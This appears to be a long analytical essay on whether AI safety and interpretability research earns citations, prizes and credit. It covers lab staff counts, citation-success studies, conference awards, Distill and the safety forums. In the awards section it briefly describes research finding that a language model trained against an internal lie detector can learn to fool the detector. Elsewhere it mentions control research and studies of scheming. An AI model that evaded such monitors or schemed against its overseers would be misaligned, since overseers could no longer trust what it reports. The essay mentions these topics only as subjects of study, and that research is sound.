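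The three companies that replied called the figures too low but still would not provide their own. Anthropic said that its share of the total, 119 people, "materially understates" the number who work on reducing risks, because safety is part of the work of all its main teams. This may be true, but the company has an interest in saying so, and nobody outside can check it. Glass.ai searched broadly, looking at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. The 373 may therefore include people who do no safety research and leave out others who do.

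Choosing what to compare them with is harder. The 11,000 employees include lawyers, recruiters and a growing number of salespeople as well as capabilities researchers. The research organisation Epoch AI studied job advertisements and found open sales posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google DeepMind, however, can rely on Google's existing sales staff to sell its Gemini models. The same number of researchers would therefore make up a smaller share of the workforce at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind.

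The totals are also changing quickly. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the company's revenue as $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and its revenue per employee as $6.6 million over the previous twelve months, which implies at least 5,000 employees. Glass.ai counted the 119 safety staff months earlier, when the company was probably smaller, so dividing 119 by the newer total would not give an accurate share.

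None of these sources gives a good count of capabilities researchers. The 3% figure almost certainly understates safety's share of research staff, since many of the other employees do no research, but the companies don't publish the numbers needed to work out by how much. Total staff numbers give a rough idea of the trend. One reader of the 2025 estimate pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, which is much faster growth than the analyst had found in safety. Safety's share may therefore have fallen inside companies even as it rose at conferences.

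### Work that the counts miss

A count of papers gives equal weight to a six-page paper by one student and a year's work by thirty engineers. It also counts a researcher with five accepted papers five times. A student who writes one paper on red-teaming and then returns to image recognition adds as much to the safety total as someone who works only on safety and publishes once. If much of the recent growth comes from people who work on safety only briefly, the number of specialists could be growing slowly even while safety's share of papers rises quickly.

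Safety research also often appears outside conferences, in blog posts, company reports and workshop papers, so a low conference count does not prove that few people work on a topic. The first count included only nine papers on control, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they want to study.

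Paper counts also miss some capabilities research, because companies have good reason to keep their best methods secret. The number of generative AI papers fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues found the decline especially steep at Google DeepMind. They mention press reports that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

This secrecy can badly distort judgments of a company based on what it publishes. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share of safety research was rising at OpenAI and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched.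 Another objected that the laboratories rarely publish research that improves their best language models, while Google DeepMind freely publishes its research in the natural sciences, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work.

The second objection also applies to the comparison between companies and universities. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capabilities research to itself will appear to care more about safety than a university that publishes both. This may explain much of the gap between the 17% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies and the 12% they found for universities. If a company became more secretive about its capabilities work, its published share of safety research would rise even if no researcher changed jobs.

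## Citation studies of interpretability and safety papers

The claim that interpretability papers get fewer citations is mostly wrong at language-processing conferences, where the best evidence comes from. Interpretability papers there are cited about as often as papers on most other subjects, though far less often than papers on large language models. Safety papers, broadly defined, average more citations than AI papers in general. Nobody seems to have published a comparison for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

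### Why averages mislead

Comparing two groups of papers by their average number of citations can be misleading, because a few papers collect most of the citations in any field and a single one can decide the result. Suppose five interpretability papers have 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 citations, and five capabilities papers have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90. The capabilities papers average 20 citations and the interpretability papers average 7. A student who saw only the averages would choose capabilities, although four of the five capabilities papers had no more citations than the least-cited interpretability paper.

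The Citation Success Index (CSI) gets round this problem. It is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, devised it to compare journals, and *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals* (2020) extended it to subfields. The formula is

CSI = Σ [P_t(>c) + ½ P_t(c)] × P_r(c),

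where the sum runs over every possible number of citations c, starting from zero. P_t(>c) is the share of papers in the first group with more than c citations, and P_t(c) is the share with exactly c. P_r(c) is the share of papers in the second group with exactly c. A tie counts as half a win, so two groups with identical records score 50%.

In the example, all five interpretability papers have more citations than the capabilities papers with 1, 2 and 3 citations. Four of them have more than the paper with 4 citations and one ties with it, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. All five have fewer than the paper with 90. The CSI is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0) / 5, or 78% in favour of interpretability, even though the capabilities papers average almost three times as many citations.

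Real journals can produce equally odd results. In 2010 *Acta Crystallographica Section A* had a higher impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) than *Nature* because of one article about SHELX, a software package that crystallographers had used since 1976 without a paper to cite. That article received 6,890 citations in a year, while the journal's next most cited article received 21. A random article from the journal had a 5% chance of having more citations than a random article from *Nature*.

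Milojević and colleagues also compared about 16,000 journals to see how the CSI usually relates to impact factor. A journal with twice the impact factor of another scores about 70% against it, and a journal needs about six times the other's impact factor to score above 90%. A journal with an impact factor of 6 scores only about 55% against one with 5. A score in the low fifties should therefore hardly matter to someone choosing a topic.

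### Interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP

*From Insights to Actions*, by Marius Mosbach and four colleagues, uses the CSI to compare the interpretability and analysis (IA) track at ACL and EMNLP with the other tracks. The team started with 9,248 papers the two conferences published from 2018 to 2023. They then added the papers that these cited and those that cited them, using the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, which gave a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The conferences had often renamed or split their tracks, so the team sorted the tracks into 27 standard ones. The IA track was the sixth largest, with 477 papers.

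The table shows, for seven other tracks, how likely a random IA paper was to have more citations than a random paper from that track in the same year. A dash means there is no score for that year.

| IA compared with | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 78.5% | 69.7% | 71.8% | 73.9% |
| Machine translation | 58.8% | 54.1% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| Machine learning | 59.2% | 49.9% | 43.9% | 51.4% |
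| Question answering | 54.0% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Summarisation | 46.9% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Ethics | – | 35.3% | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Large language models | – | – | – | 29.1% |

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that IA papers have a higher citation impact than papers in other tracks, which is too strong. IA scored above 50% against 16 of 17 other tracks in 2020, 8 of 17 in 2021, 11 of 17 in 2022, and 18 of 20 in 2023, when it lost only to ethics and large language models. Its widest leads are usually over linguistic subjects such as syntax, which few people choosing between interpretability and capabilities would consider. IA and the machine learning track do about equally well. IA's score against that track fell from 59.2% to 43.9% in two years and then recovered to 51.4%. The study gives no margins of error, but with one or two hundred papers on each side, chance alone could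 easily move a score by three or four points.

IA papers were cited less than papers in the large language models track, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance, even though that track had only 83 papers. A random paper from the track had more citations than a random IA paper 71% of the time. Between journals, that figure would correspond to about twice the average citations. This track is probably the closest of all to capabilities research at the frontier laboratories, so the claim about citations holds here. But the evidence comes from one year, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, when nearly everyone in the field was turning to large language models and needed papers on them to cite. The gap may reflect the popularity of the topic more than a general advantage for capabilities research. IA papers did about as well in citations as papers in the machine learning track, which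 also contains plenty of work on making models perform better.

The ethics results don't fit well with the idea that researchers mostly cite what they can build on. Ethics papers scored higher than IA papers in all three years that have a score, even though they are further from improving model performance than most interpretability papers are.

Two choices in the study may affect how widely its results apply. Mosbach and colleagues counted the EMNLP 2023 track "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as part of IA. Some of its papers were probably about building language models, which may have raised the 2023 scores. They also defined IA broadly, including any paper that mainly tries to understand how language systems behave or work internally. Of the fifty most-cited IA papers, 32% had evaluation as a main contribution. A student planning to work on circuit tracing can't assume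 that the average for the track applies to that work.

Another problem is that the CSI compares accepted papers, while the claim is about equally good papers. If reviewers distrusted interpretability and accepted only the best of it, the accepted interpretability papers would be unusually good and should collect more citations than other accepted papers. Equal citation counts would then suggest that IA papers were cited less than they deserved. The study has no data on rejected papers, so it can't rule this out.

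### Who cites interpretability papers, and what for

A small group of researchers can accumulate high citation counts by citing one another. To check for this, Mosbach and colleagues needed to know the subject of every citing paper, but most of those papers had appeared outside ACL and EMNLP, so they trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract. Its overall accuracy was modest, with an F1 score of 0.61 across the tracks (F1 combines false labels and missed papers into one measure, where 1 is perfect). It did better at recognising IA papers. It correctly classified 82 of 105 papers that researchers had named as influential IA work, and 488 of 556 papers that two team members had labelled by hand. In the hand-labelled set, every paper it marked as IA was IA, but it found only 42% of the IA papers.

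According to the classifier, most citations to IA papers come from outside IA. The team regards the IA papers that the classifier missed as a conservative error, but they could inflate this result, because a citation from an unrecognised IA paper can be counted as coming from outside. The team also checked the result using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks it knew. Of the 2,283 citations to IA papers in this smaller set, 846 (37.1%) came from other IA papers and nearly two thirds came from outside IA.

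By the classifier's labels, IA gets about an average share of its citations from other tracks. People who build and improve models evidently read research on how models work. In the smaller set, 11.2% of the references in large language model papers went to IA papers, compared with 1.3% in sentiment analysis papers. By the classifier's labels, efficient methods, machine learning and large language models were also among the tracks that cited IA most. IA papers also tend to connect separate parts of the literature. The typical IA paper ranked second only to the typical large language model paper on betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others.

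However, a citation may mean that a new study used a paper's method, or only that it mentioned the paper in its introduction. Influential IA papers get most of their citations as background, while the most cited papers on other subjects get most of theirs for their methods. Many of the latter introduced something that other researchers could use directly, such as HotpotQA (a set of test questions), BART (a language model) and prefix-tuning (a way to adapt a model to a new task with little compute).

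Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the fifty most cited papers outside IA. Of these, 22 drew heavily on at least one IA paper and 28 on none, according to Semantic Scholar's automatic label for influential citations. They conclude that the most influential work acknowledges IA findings but probably isn't driven by them. That may well be right, but the figures aren't enough to establish it. Strongly influencing 22 of the top fifty papers seems rather a lot for one track among 27, and the study gives no matching figure for machine translation or any other track.

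The evidence of influence is better further down the ranking. The team examined 456 papers from outside IA that had drawn heavily on one of the ten most cited IA papers, and a third of them proposed new methods. Several papers that propose new ways of teaching a model through examples in its prompt cite an analysis of what such examples contribute. Many papers on methods for reducing bias cite datasets of stereotypes that the study counts as IA. This fits the measurement argument's prediction that safety and interpretability papers do better when they give other researchers something to test against.

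The complaint that interpretability has little impact is therefore partly true. A hiring committee that looked only at citation totals would see nothing wrong with an IA researcher's record, but it might be less impressed if it asked which well-known system or method had come out of the researcher's work.

### What language researchers think of it

Citations miss some kinds of influence. Language researchers now use the term "residual stream", which comes from interpretability research, but they may never cite the paper that introduced it. Mosbach and colleagues therefore also surveyed 138 people in the field between March and June 2024. All but five considered interpretability and analysis (IA) research important. Of the 61% who did not work on IA, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it had changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Only nine respondents said it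 did not affect their work.

These answers probably overstate how much the field appreciates interpretability research. The team recruited partly through its own contacts, and people who care about interpretability are more likely to fill in a twelve-minute questionnaire about it. About 39% of respondents worked on the science of language models, the category that included interpretability, while IA papers make up only about 7% of the papers whose track the team knew. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 41%, and only five respondents were full professors, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who decide on jobs.

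The respondents were a friendly audience, so their reservations are more informative. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without IA findings, but not that it would have been impossible. People who worked on IA or read a lot of it rated its contribution lower than outsiders did, possibly because they know the field better or because outsiders come across only its best papers. Among respondents, 72% thought IA very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning, but 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models, where it scored worst of the five areas in the survey.

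The team also asked what was missing from IA research. A quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a big picture, and others complained that the findings had little practical use. A tenth said that researchers had no agreed methods, which makes it hard to judge the quality of their work. The argument from measurement predicts this complaint, but only about four of the 42 people who answered made it. Some of the people who found IA of no use in their own work believed that a good model needed only scale and performance.

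Other respondents objected to judging IA by its usefulness at all. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me," which is the attitude that the argument from curiosity predicts. Another pointed out that the survey asked whether IA was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time. Someone choosing a topic has to decide the second question, so a person could sincerely call IA important and still never consider working on it.

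### Safety papers in general

The main source for safety research as a whole is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports an average of 33 citations for safety articles from 2017 to 2022, compared with 16 for all AI articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023 and reports averages of 28 and 16. Both comparisons run counter to the claim that working on safety earns a researcher fewer citations.

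But these figures compare very broad groups. ETO counts research as safety if it focuses on making AI systems do what their makers intend in the real world, with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, testing systems in use, and some work on how people interact with AI. The safety average includes interpretability papers but doesn't show how often those papers are cited. ETO also notes that papers justified mainly by benchmark gains are less likely to meet its definition. That helps keep capabilities research out of the safety group, but the classifier behind the figures makes mistakes. ETO trained it with the help of keyword rules that needed to be right only about three-quarters of the time.

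The comparison group is a bigger problem. "AI articles of all kinds" includes tens of thousands of articles on minor applications in little-read journals as well as the papers at ICML. The average AI article is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher at a good university gives up by leaving capabilities work. If safety papers come disproportionately from strong institutions, they would average more citations whatever their topic.

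Where authors work probably explains part of the difference in citations between safety papers and AI papers as a whole. ETO found that authors at Chinese organisations were less common relative to American authors in safety research than in AI as a whole, and average citations vary widely by where authors work. In ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author average 48.1 citations, those with a Chinese author 35.5 and those with an Indian author 13. Microsoft's 326 safety articles average 99.7.

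A changing mix of countries may also explain part of the fall from 33 to 28. The American share of safety articles was 40% in the first edition and 30% in the second. Moving the period by one year could hardly cause so large a drop, so ETO's data or methods probably changed as well. The fall from 33 to 28 therefore doesn't show that interest in safety papers is fading.

A minority of highly cited papers also raises the American average to 48 citations per safety article. ETO's *Documentation* defines an article as top-cited if it is in the most cited tenth for its year. Of the 11,829 American safety articles, 1,643 are top-cited, with an average of 235.3 citations. These figures imply that top-cited articles are 14% of the American total but have about 68% of its citations. The other 10,186 articles average about 18, which is probably much closer to what a new American safety paper will receive.

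### The chance of a very big hit

An ambitious researcher might choose capabilities research for a better chance of writing a very highly cited paper, even if most of their papers had middling citation counts. The CSI can't test this because it treats a lead of one citation the same as a lead of ten thousand.

The most cited AI papers receive a very large share of all citations. A 2022 analysis of Semantic Scholar data looked at 5,155 papers published by twelve leading AI conferences in 2016. The top 1% received 52.7% of the citations, the top 0.1% received 30.4%, and the bottom half received 2.8%. The paper that introduced the Adam optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a network's internal numbers during training, received 11.6% by itself. The data are approximate, since Adam appeared at ICLR in 2015, but without it the top 1% would still have about 46% of the citations.

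People who think capabilities work offers better odds of being widely cited can point to Adam. Nearly everyone who trains a network needs an optimiser, and those who use Adam cite the paper. SHELX, BART and HotpotQA became famous in much the same way.

These examples show what a hit looks like, but the odds of producing one depend on how many people tried and failed. Thousands of capabilities papers from those years got little attention. Capabilities research was also so much larger that it would have produced nearly all the hits even if every topic had offered the same chance. In 2019, safety made up 0.3% of papers at the main conferences. If the share was similar in 2016, the expected number of safety papers among the 52 in the top 1% is about 0.2, so finding none would not show that safety papers had a lower chance.

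Some interpretability papers are also highly cited. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers on explaining AI systems. Among computer science papers, the ones cited most by the computer scientists in his collection introduced LIME and SHAP, two methods for showing which parts of an input led a model to its answer. Like Adam, these are tools that other people can use. Introducing a tool may affect a paper's chance of being highly cited more than whether it is about capabilities or interpretability. However, Jacovi does not compare his collection with the rest of machine learning, and he warns that it leans towards influential papers, so it doesn't show how likely an interpretability paper is to become highly cited either.

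The most cited papers strongly influence any average, so the ETO averages are a better guide to how often hits occur than to the typical paper. Safety papers could hardly average 28 citations, against 16 for AI papers, if they were much less likely to become hits. This is some evidence against the idea that capabilities work offers better odds of a hit, but it is weak because the AI average includes so many minor papers.

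The effect of a paper's topic on its citations is also hard to separate from the effect of who wrote it. The 2022 analysis covered 26,381 researchers who led at least one paper at the twelve conferences between 2016 and 2020. The top 1% of them received 35.5% of the citations to papers they had led. For researchers who led their first such paper in 2015, the analysis also compared citations to their 2016–2017 papers with citations to their 2018–2020 papers. The correlation was 0.55 on a logarithmic scale, which is too high for success to be mostly luck. Talent, a rich laboratory or a popular topic could each produce it. Measuring the topic's contribution would require following researchers who changed topic, which the analysis did not do.

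### The main machine learning conferences

Results from ACL and EMNLP may not hold at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where papers collect citations on a different scale. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) gives totals that work out at about 230 citations per paper for ICLR and 127 for NeurIPS, against 98 for ACL and 81 for EMNLP. If interpretability papers are more likely than capabilities papers to end up at ACL instead of ICLR, their authors may lose citations through the choice of conference, and a comparison within ACL would not measure that loss.

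The claim that interpretability papers collect fewer citations remains untested at the main machine learning conferences. Three recent studies address related questions, but none compares citations by topic. Silva examined what safety papers are about, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined how far safety and ethics researchers work together. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) matched NeurIPS papers with their citation counts to test whether readable papers are cited more. It found that they are, slightly, with sentences about one word shorter in the most cited tenth of papers than in the least cited tenth.

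The test would not be difficult to run. The researchers who classified every paper at the three conferences have published their list of safety papers. ETO's *Documentation* describes a similar set of safety labels for OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that also records citations. Anyone could match the safety papers with their citation counts and calculate the CSI for each topic and year.

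The test would need to account for who funded the research, because AI papers funded by big tech companies are cited more (*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, 2025). Safety makes up a larger share of published generative AI research at leading companies than at universities, so company funding could make the topic look more rewarding than it is. The test would also have to rely on fairly few papers for now, because three quarters of the safety papers on the list date from 2025 or 2026 and have had little time to collect citations. That leaves 585 older ones.

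## Awards, publication venues and public credit

In the latest round of prizes at the main conferences, safety and interpretability papers won roughly in proportion to their numbers. There are too few prizes to draw a firm conclusion, but this result doesn't support the complaint that the field withholds recognition. Credit outside the conferences is harder to judge. Many safety researchers publish on company websites and forums, where a good article can make its author well known in a small community but add little to an academic CV.

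### The latest prizes

Each of the three main conferences gives awards to a handful of its accepted papers every year. NeurIPS (2025) announced seven winners. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three, and *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, plus two position papers (papers that argue for a view). NeurIPS (2026) is holding the next conference in December and has not yet announced winners.

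The table sorts the 17 winning papers by main aim, based on the announcements. A paper counts as safety if its main aim is to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm, and as interpretability if its main aim is to explain a trained model through its internal workings. Papers that explain models in other ways, such as testing their behaviour or proving results about how they learn, have a separate label.

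| Prize | Paper | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, best paper | *Artificial Hivemind* | Explaining models |
| NeurIPS 2025, best paper | *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* | Improving models |
| NeurIPS 2025, best paper | *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* | Improving models |
| NeurIPS 2025, best paper | *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* | Explaining models |
| NeurIPS 2025, runner-up | *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* | Explaining models |
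| NeurIPS 2025, runner-up | *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* | General theory |
| NeurIPS 2025, runner-up | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | Interpretability |
| ICLR 2026, outstanding paper | *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* | Explaining models |
| ICLR 2026, outstanding paper | *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* | Explaining models |
| ICLR 2026, honourable mention | *The Polar Express* | Improving models |
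| ICML 2026, outstanding paper | *The Flexibility Trap* | Improving models |
| ICML 2026, outstanding paper | *High-Accuracy Sampling for Diffusion Models and Log-Concave Distributions* | General theory |
| ICML 2026, honourable mention | *The Obfuscation Atlas* | Safety and interpretability |
| ICML 2026, honourable mention | *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* | Improving models |
| ICML 2026, honourable mention | *How much can language models memorize?* | Explaining models |
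| ICML 2026, honourable mention | *A Random Matrix Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* | Explaining models |
| ICML 2026, honourable mention | *To Grok Grokking* | Explaining models |

Two of the 17 papers (12%) meet the rule, and neither took a top prize. *The Obfuscation Atlas* examines training a language model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity, which can teach the model to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. It classifies the ways this training can go wrong and finds that a heavy penalty for detected lies helps if the training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* starts from the finding that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. It argues that this overlap largely explains why bigger models perform better.

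Safety papers, including those on interpretability, made up 6.1% of accepted papers in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026 so far. If judges had drawn the 17 winners at random from the accepted papers, an average of about 1.3 would have been safety papers, with a 36% chance of two or more and a 27% chance of none. The two safety papers that won are therefore little evidence of whether the judges were biased, and a result of none would have been little evidence too.

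The result also depends on how the papers are labelled. The language model that classified the accepted papers might not have put the superposition paper under safety, which would leave one winner against an expected 1.3. *Artificial Hivemind* nearly qualifies as safety, and counting it would bring the total to three. It reports that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and its abstract mentions long-term safety risks.

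The table excludes the two ICML position papers because they are not technical work, but both are about harm. The winner warns that alignment researchers are building tools that censors could use. The runner-up criticises deepfake researchers for neglecting non-consensual sexual images. ICML gave its top position paper award to a critique of alignment research, which brings the subject attention but hardly rewards people for doing alignment research.

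Safety papers have won top prizes in earlier years. One of the three outstanding papers at ICLR 2025 showed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a chatbot's answer. One of the ten best papers at ICML 2024 tested whether a debate between language models helps a judge reach the truth. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often safety papers win. The number of prizes also varies from year to year. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) lists six outstanding papers, but there were only two a year later. One of the six is about guarantees for a model's predictions, which some broader counts would include as safety research.

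### What the judges seem to like

Ten of the 17 winning papers mainly explain something about models (counting the two interpretability papers), and only five mainly improve them. This is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's description of a field where a paper succeeds by setting a record on a benchmark. One NeurIPS runner-up reported the negative result that a popular kind of reinforcement learning helps a model reach answers more efficiently but doesn't teach it to solve problems that the original model could not. The ICLR committee honoured *The Polar Express*, which presents a method for improving a training procedure, although its measured gains "were at times modest".

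An ambitious student who studied the list of winners would not conclude that explaining models is a bad way to get noticed. Prizes may be a special case, though, and reviewers of ordinary submissions may care more about benchmark scores.

Two safety researchers argued in a 2022 essay that best paper awards mean very little, because they predict long-term impact poorly and strongly favour theory, which they thought now tends to have less impact than other work in machine learning. They also said that some computer vision awards go to people who the judges think need or deserve a career boost. They gave no figures on awards. The closest evidence they cited was an analysis of ICLR 2020, which found that reviewers' scores hardly predicted a paper's later citations after controlling for acceptance.

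The latest prizes are reasonably consistent with the claim that judges favour theory. At least six of the 17 papers are mainly mathematical, which seems a lot in a field that advances mostly by experiment, though we can't be sure without knowing the share of theory among all accepted papers. The ICML committee also praised *The Obfuscation Atlas* for combining experiments with proofs. If judges do favour theory, most safety and interpretability researchers are at a disadvantage, but so are most capabilities researchers, because both groups mainly run experiments.

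Another reason not to read much into one year's awards is how committees choose them. At ICLR, the committee considered 36 papers that an area chair had flagged or reviewers had scored very highly. Each of the 12 members took three papers and could normally put forward at most one, and seven put forward none. Members consulted experts on each paper's subject, but most papers were still eliminated by the one member responsible for them. Kamath and colleagues call the process "inherently subjective" and concede that experts disagree about some of the best research.

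ICML started with 53 award candidates and made sure they came from all eight of its subject areas. The programme chairs cut them to 22, looking among other things for a variety of topics and for interest "beyond a niche subcommunity". The preference for variety helps a small field such as interpretability, but the preference for broad interest may hurt it.

ICML's judges read anonymised papers, while ICLR's could see the authors' names. An ICLR committee member suggested hiding the names, but the committee thought this would be hard to enforce, partly because the list of accepted papers was already public. Merton would expect famous authors to benefit when judges can see their names. The announcement contains no evidence that they did, and three winners are far too few to test it.

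Prizes for lasting influence will favour capabilities research for some years, whatever the judges think. ICML's 2026 Test of Time award went to a 2016 paper on reinforcement learning, which Agarwal and colleagues credit with shaping how companies now train language models. The organisers considered every paper from ICML 2016 and shortlisted eight based on citations and reputation. Few of the 2016 papers can have been about safety, which was still a tiny topic at the main conferences in 2019. Papers from the recent boom in safety research will not be eligible until the 2030s.

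### Distill and "Research Debt"

Olah was trying to change how the field gives credit well before interpretability became popular. In March 2017 he and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google, launched *Distill*, an online journal for machine learning articles with interactive diagrams. They explained their reasons in an essay called "Research Debt". The name comes from software, where programmers who take shortcuts make more work for whoever works on the code next. Researchers who publish an idea without explaining it well make more work for their readers in the same way. An extra week spent on the explanation might save thousands of readers an hour each, but the author has to do all the extra work.

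Olah and Carter called the work of explaining ideas well "distillation". They believed that many people wanted to do it but could not because it offered no career path, and that the underlying problem was that colleagues did not see it as a real research contribution. Their remedy was to publish explanations in *Distill* as peer-reviewed journal articles, which researchers could list on a CV like any other. *Distill*'s founders also announced a prize for clear writing.

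*Distill* published well-known work, including the early articles on circuits by Olah's team at OpenAI. But in July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break and warned that it might become indefinite. The volunteers who ran the journal were burning out. Editors also found it awkward to help authors improve their articles and then judge the same articles impartially. They were no longer sure that a journal was better than encouraging people to publish on their own websites.

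More importantly for the recognition argument, the editors no longer thought that the main obstacle was a lack of legitimacy. After several years of offering authors legitimacy, they thought that few people produced such articles because doing so took an enormous amount of work and an unusual mix of scientific and design skills.

This is testimony, but it deserves some weight because it comes from people who had built a journal on the opposite assumption. It does not refute the recognition argument for interpretability in general, because most interpretability papers have ordinary graphs and need no designer. *Distill* was also a small new journal, and a hiring committee that had never heard of it may have given its authors little of the credit the founders intended.

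### Publishing on company sites and forums

After Olah moved to Anthropic, his team kept the style of the journal *Distill* but no longer published in it. Since December 2021, the company has published much of its interpretability research as the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of long illustrated articles on a dedicated website. Other researchers can cite these articles like any paper, but an article that never goes through a conference can't win one of its prizes.

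In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues published "Toy Models of Superposition" in the Anthropic series. Researchers elsewhere later won a NeurIPS prize for a paper that developed the idea further, with experiments built on a small artificial network from the article. The prize-winning paper's abstract calls this network "Anthropic's toy model". Its reference list presumably credits Elhage's team, but readers of the prize announcement saw only the company's name.

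How much conference acceptance matters depends on the author's job. Anthropic can judge its researchers' work directly, but a doctoral student who wants to become a professor needs accepted papers. The Transformer Circuits articles are a poor model for most people because they had a famous author and a well-known company behind them from the start. A student at a little-known university who put the same articles on a personal website might get few readers.

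Conferences can recognise some work published elsewhere. NeurIPS will present 88 journal papers at its 2026 meeting, including one on finding circuits in models. All 88 passed peer review at one of three established journals, so a company article or forum post would first have to become a journal paper to qualify.

Capabilities researchers also rely less on conferences than they used to. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site *Transformer*, that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. He suggests that researchers have less reason to submit to NeurIPS or ICML if their standing depends on how many likes they get. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares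 to three years in other fields.

Capabilities and alignment research reach different readers. A preprint about a better architecture reaches the whole field through the usual channels, while many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to the publication Transformer, an author can join the Alignment Forum only by earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

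An author can gain a lot of standing on these forums. One participant in an online discussion argued that people in the growing field can gain "a huge amount of status" by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. The participant thought that, without agreed standards, people would be tempted to coin new terms, use impressive but unhelpful mathematics and seek insiders' approval, but conceded that most people in the field care too much about the problem to do this just for their careers. If this is even half right, alignment researchers do get recognition, but from a community whose opinion may matter little to a university department.

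### Is safety research too insular?

Some researchers think safety specialists are themselves responsible for their lack of academic credit. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. According to Transformer, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. None of these reasons involves hostile reviewers. Krueger has also written that some established academics look at LessWrong and see confident people who know very little.

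Some language researchers say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods. If they are right, the academics who had the ideas first are also losing credit. Such rediscovery might also help to explain the hostile reviews that some interpretability researchers report, because a reviewer who sees an old method under a new name has a good reason to reject the paper.

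Other critics think a close-knit community is too easily convinced by its own results. A group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. They thought a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed in the danger might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

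*Transformer*'s main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also among the largest funders of safety research. The outlet therefore has little to gain from calling the field insular, which makes its criticism somewhat more credible. But most of its evidence consists of interviews and quotations, and people with no complaint are less likely to appear in an article about insularity.

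Several readers of Transformer disagreed with the article. One thought that most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because training programmes had recruited mainly from a small circle before ChatGPT but now advertised to outsiders. This reader also doubted that academia was any less insular. Another claimed that most participants in MATS, the mentoring programme, publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing work that academics find uninteresting. The same reader added that MATS sponsors NeurIPS and that the British government's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve traditional academics. A third dismissed peer review as a waste of months on papers that nobody reads. But a reader who runs a safety programme agreed with the article that the community rushes and doesn't check its assumptions carefully enough.

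These replies are also testimony, and some come from people with a stake in the matter. The claim about MATS would be easy to check against a list of participants and their papers.

The count of conference papers is the best measured evidence on insularity, and only 16% of its safety papers from 2026 had a visible tie to the organisations and funders that promote safety work. The rest came mostly from academics and company researchers, who presumably earn credit in the ordinary way. The criticism that safety research is insular doesn't describe the field as a whole, though it may well be true of the specialist organisations, especially those that publish mainly on forums. It also can't explain why a professor with no ties to these organisations would avoid the subject.

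### Credit inside companies

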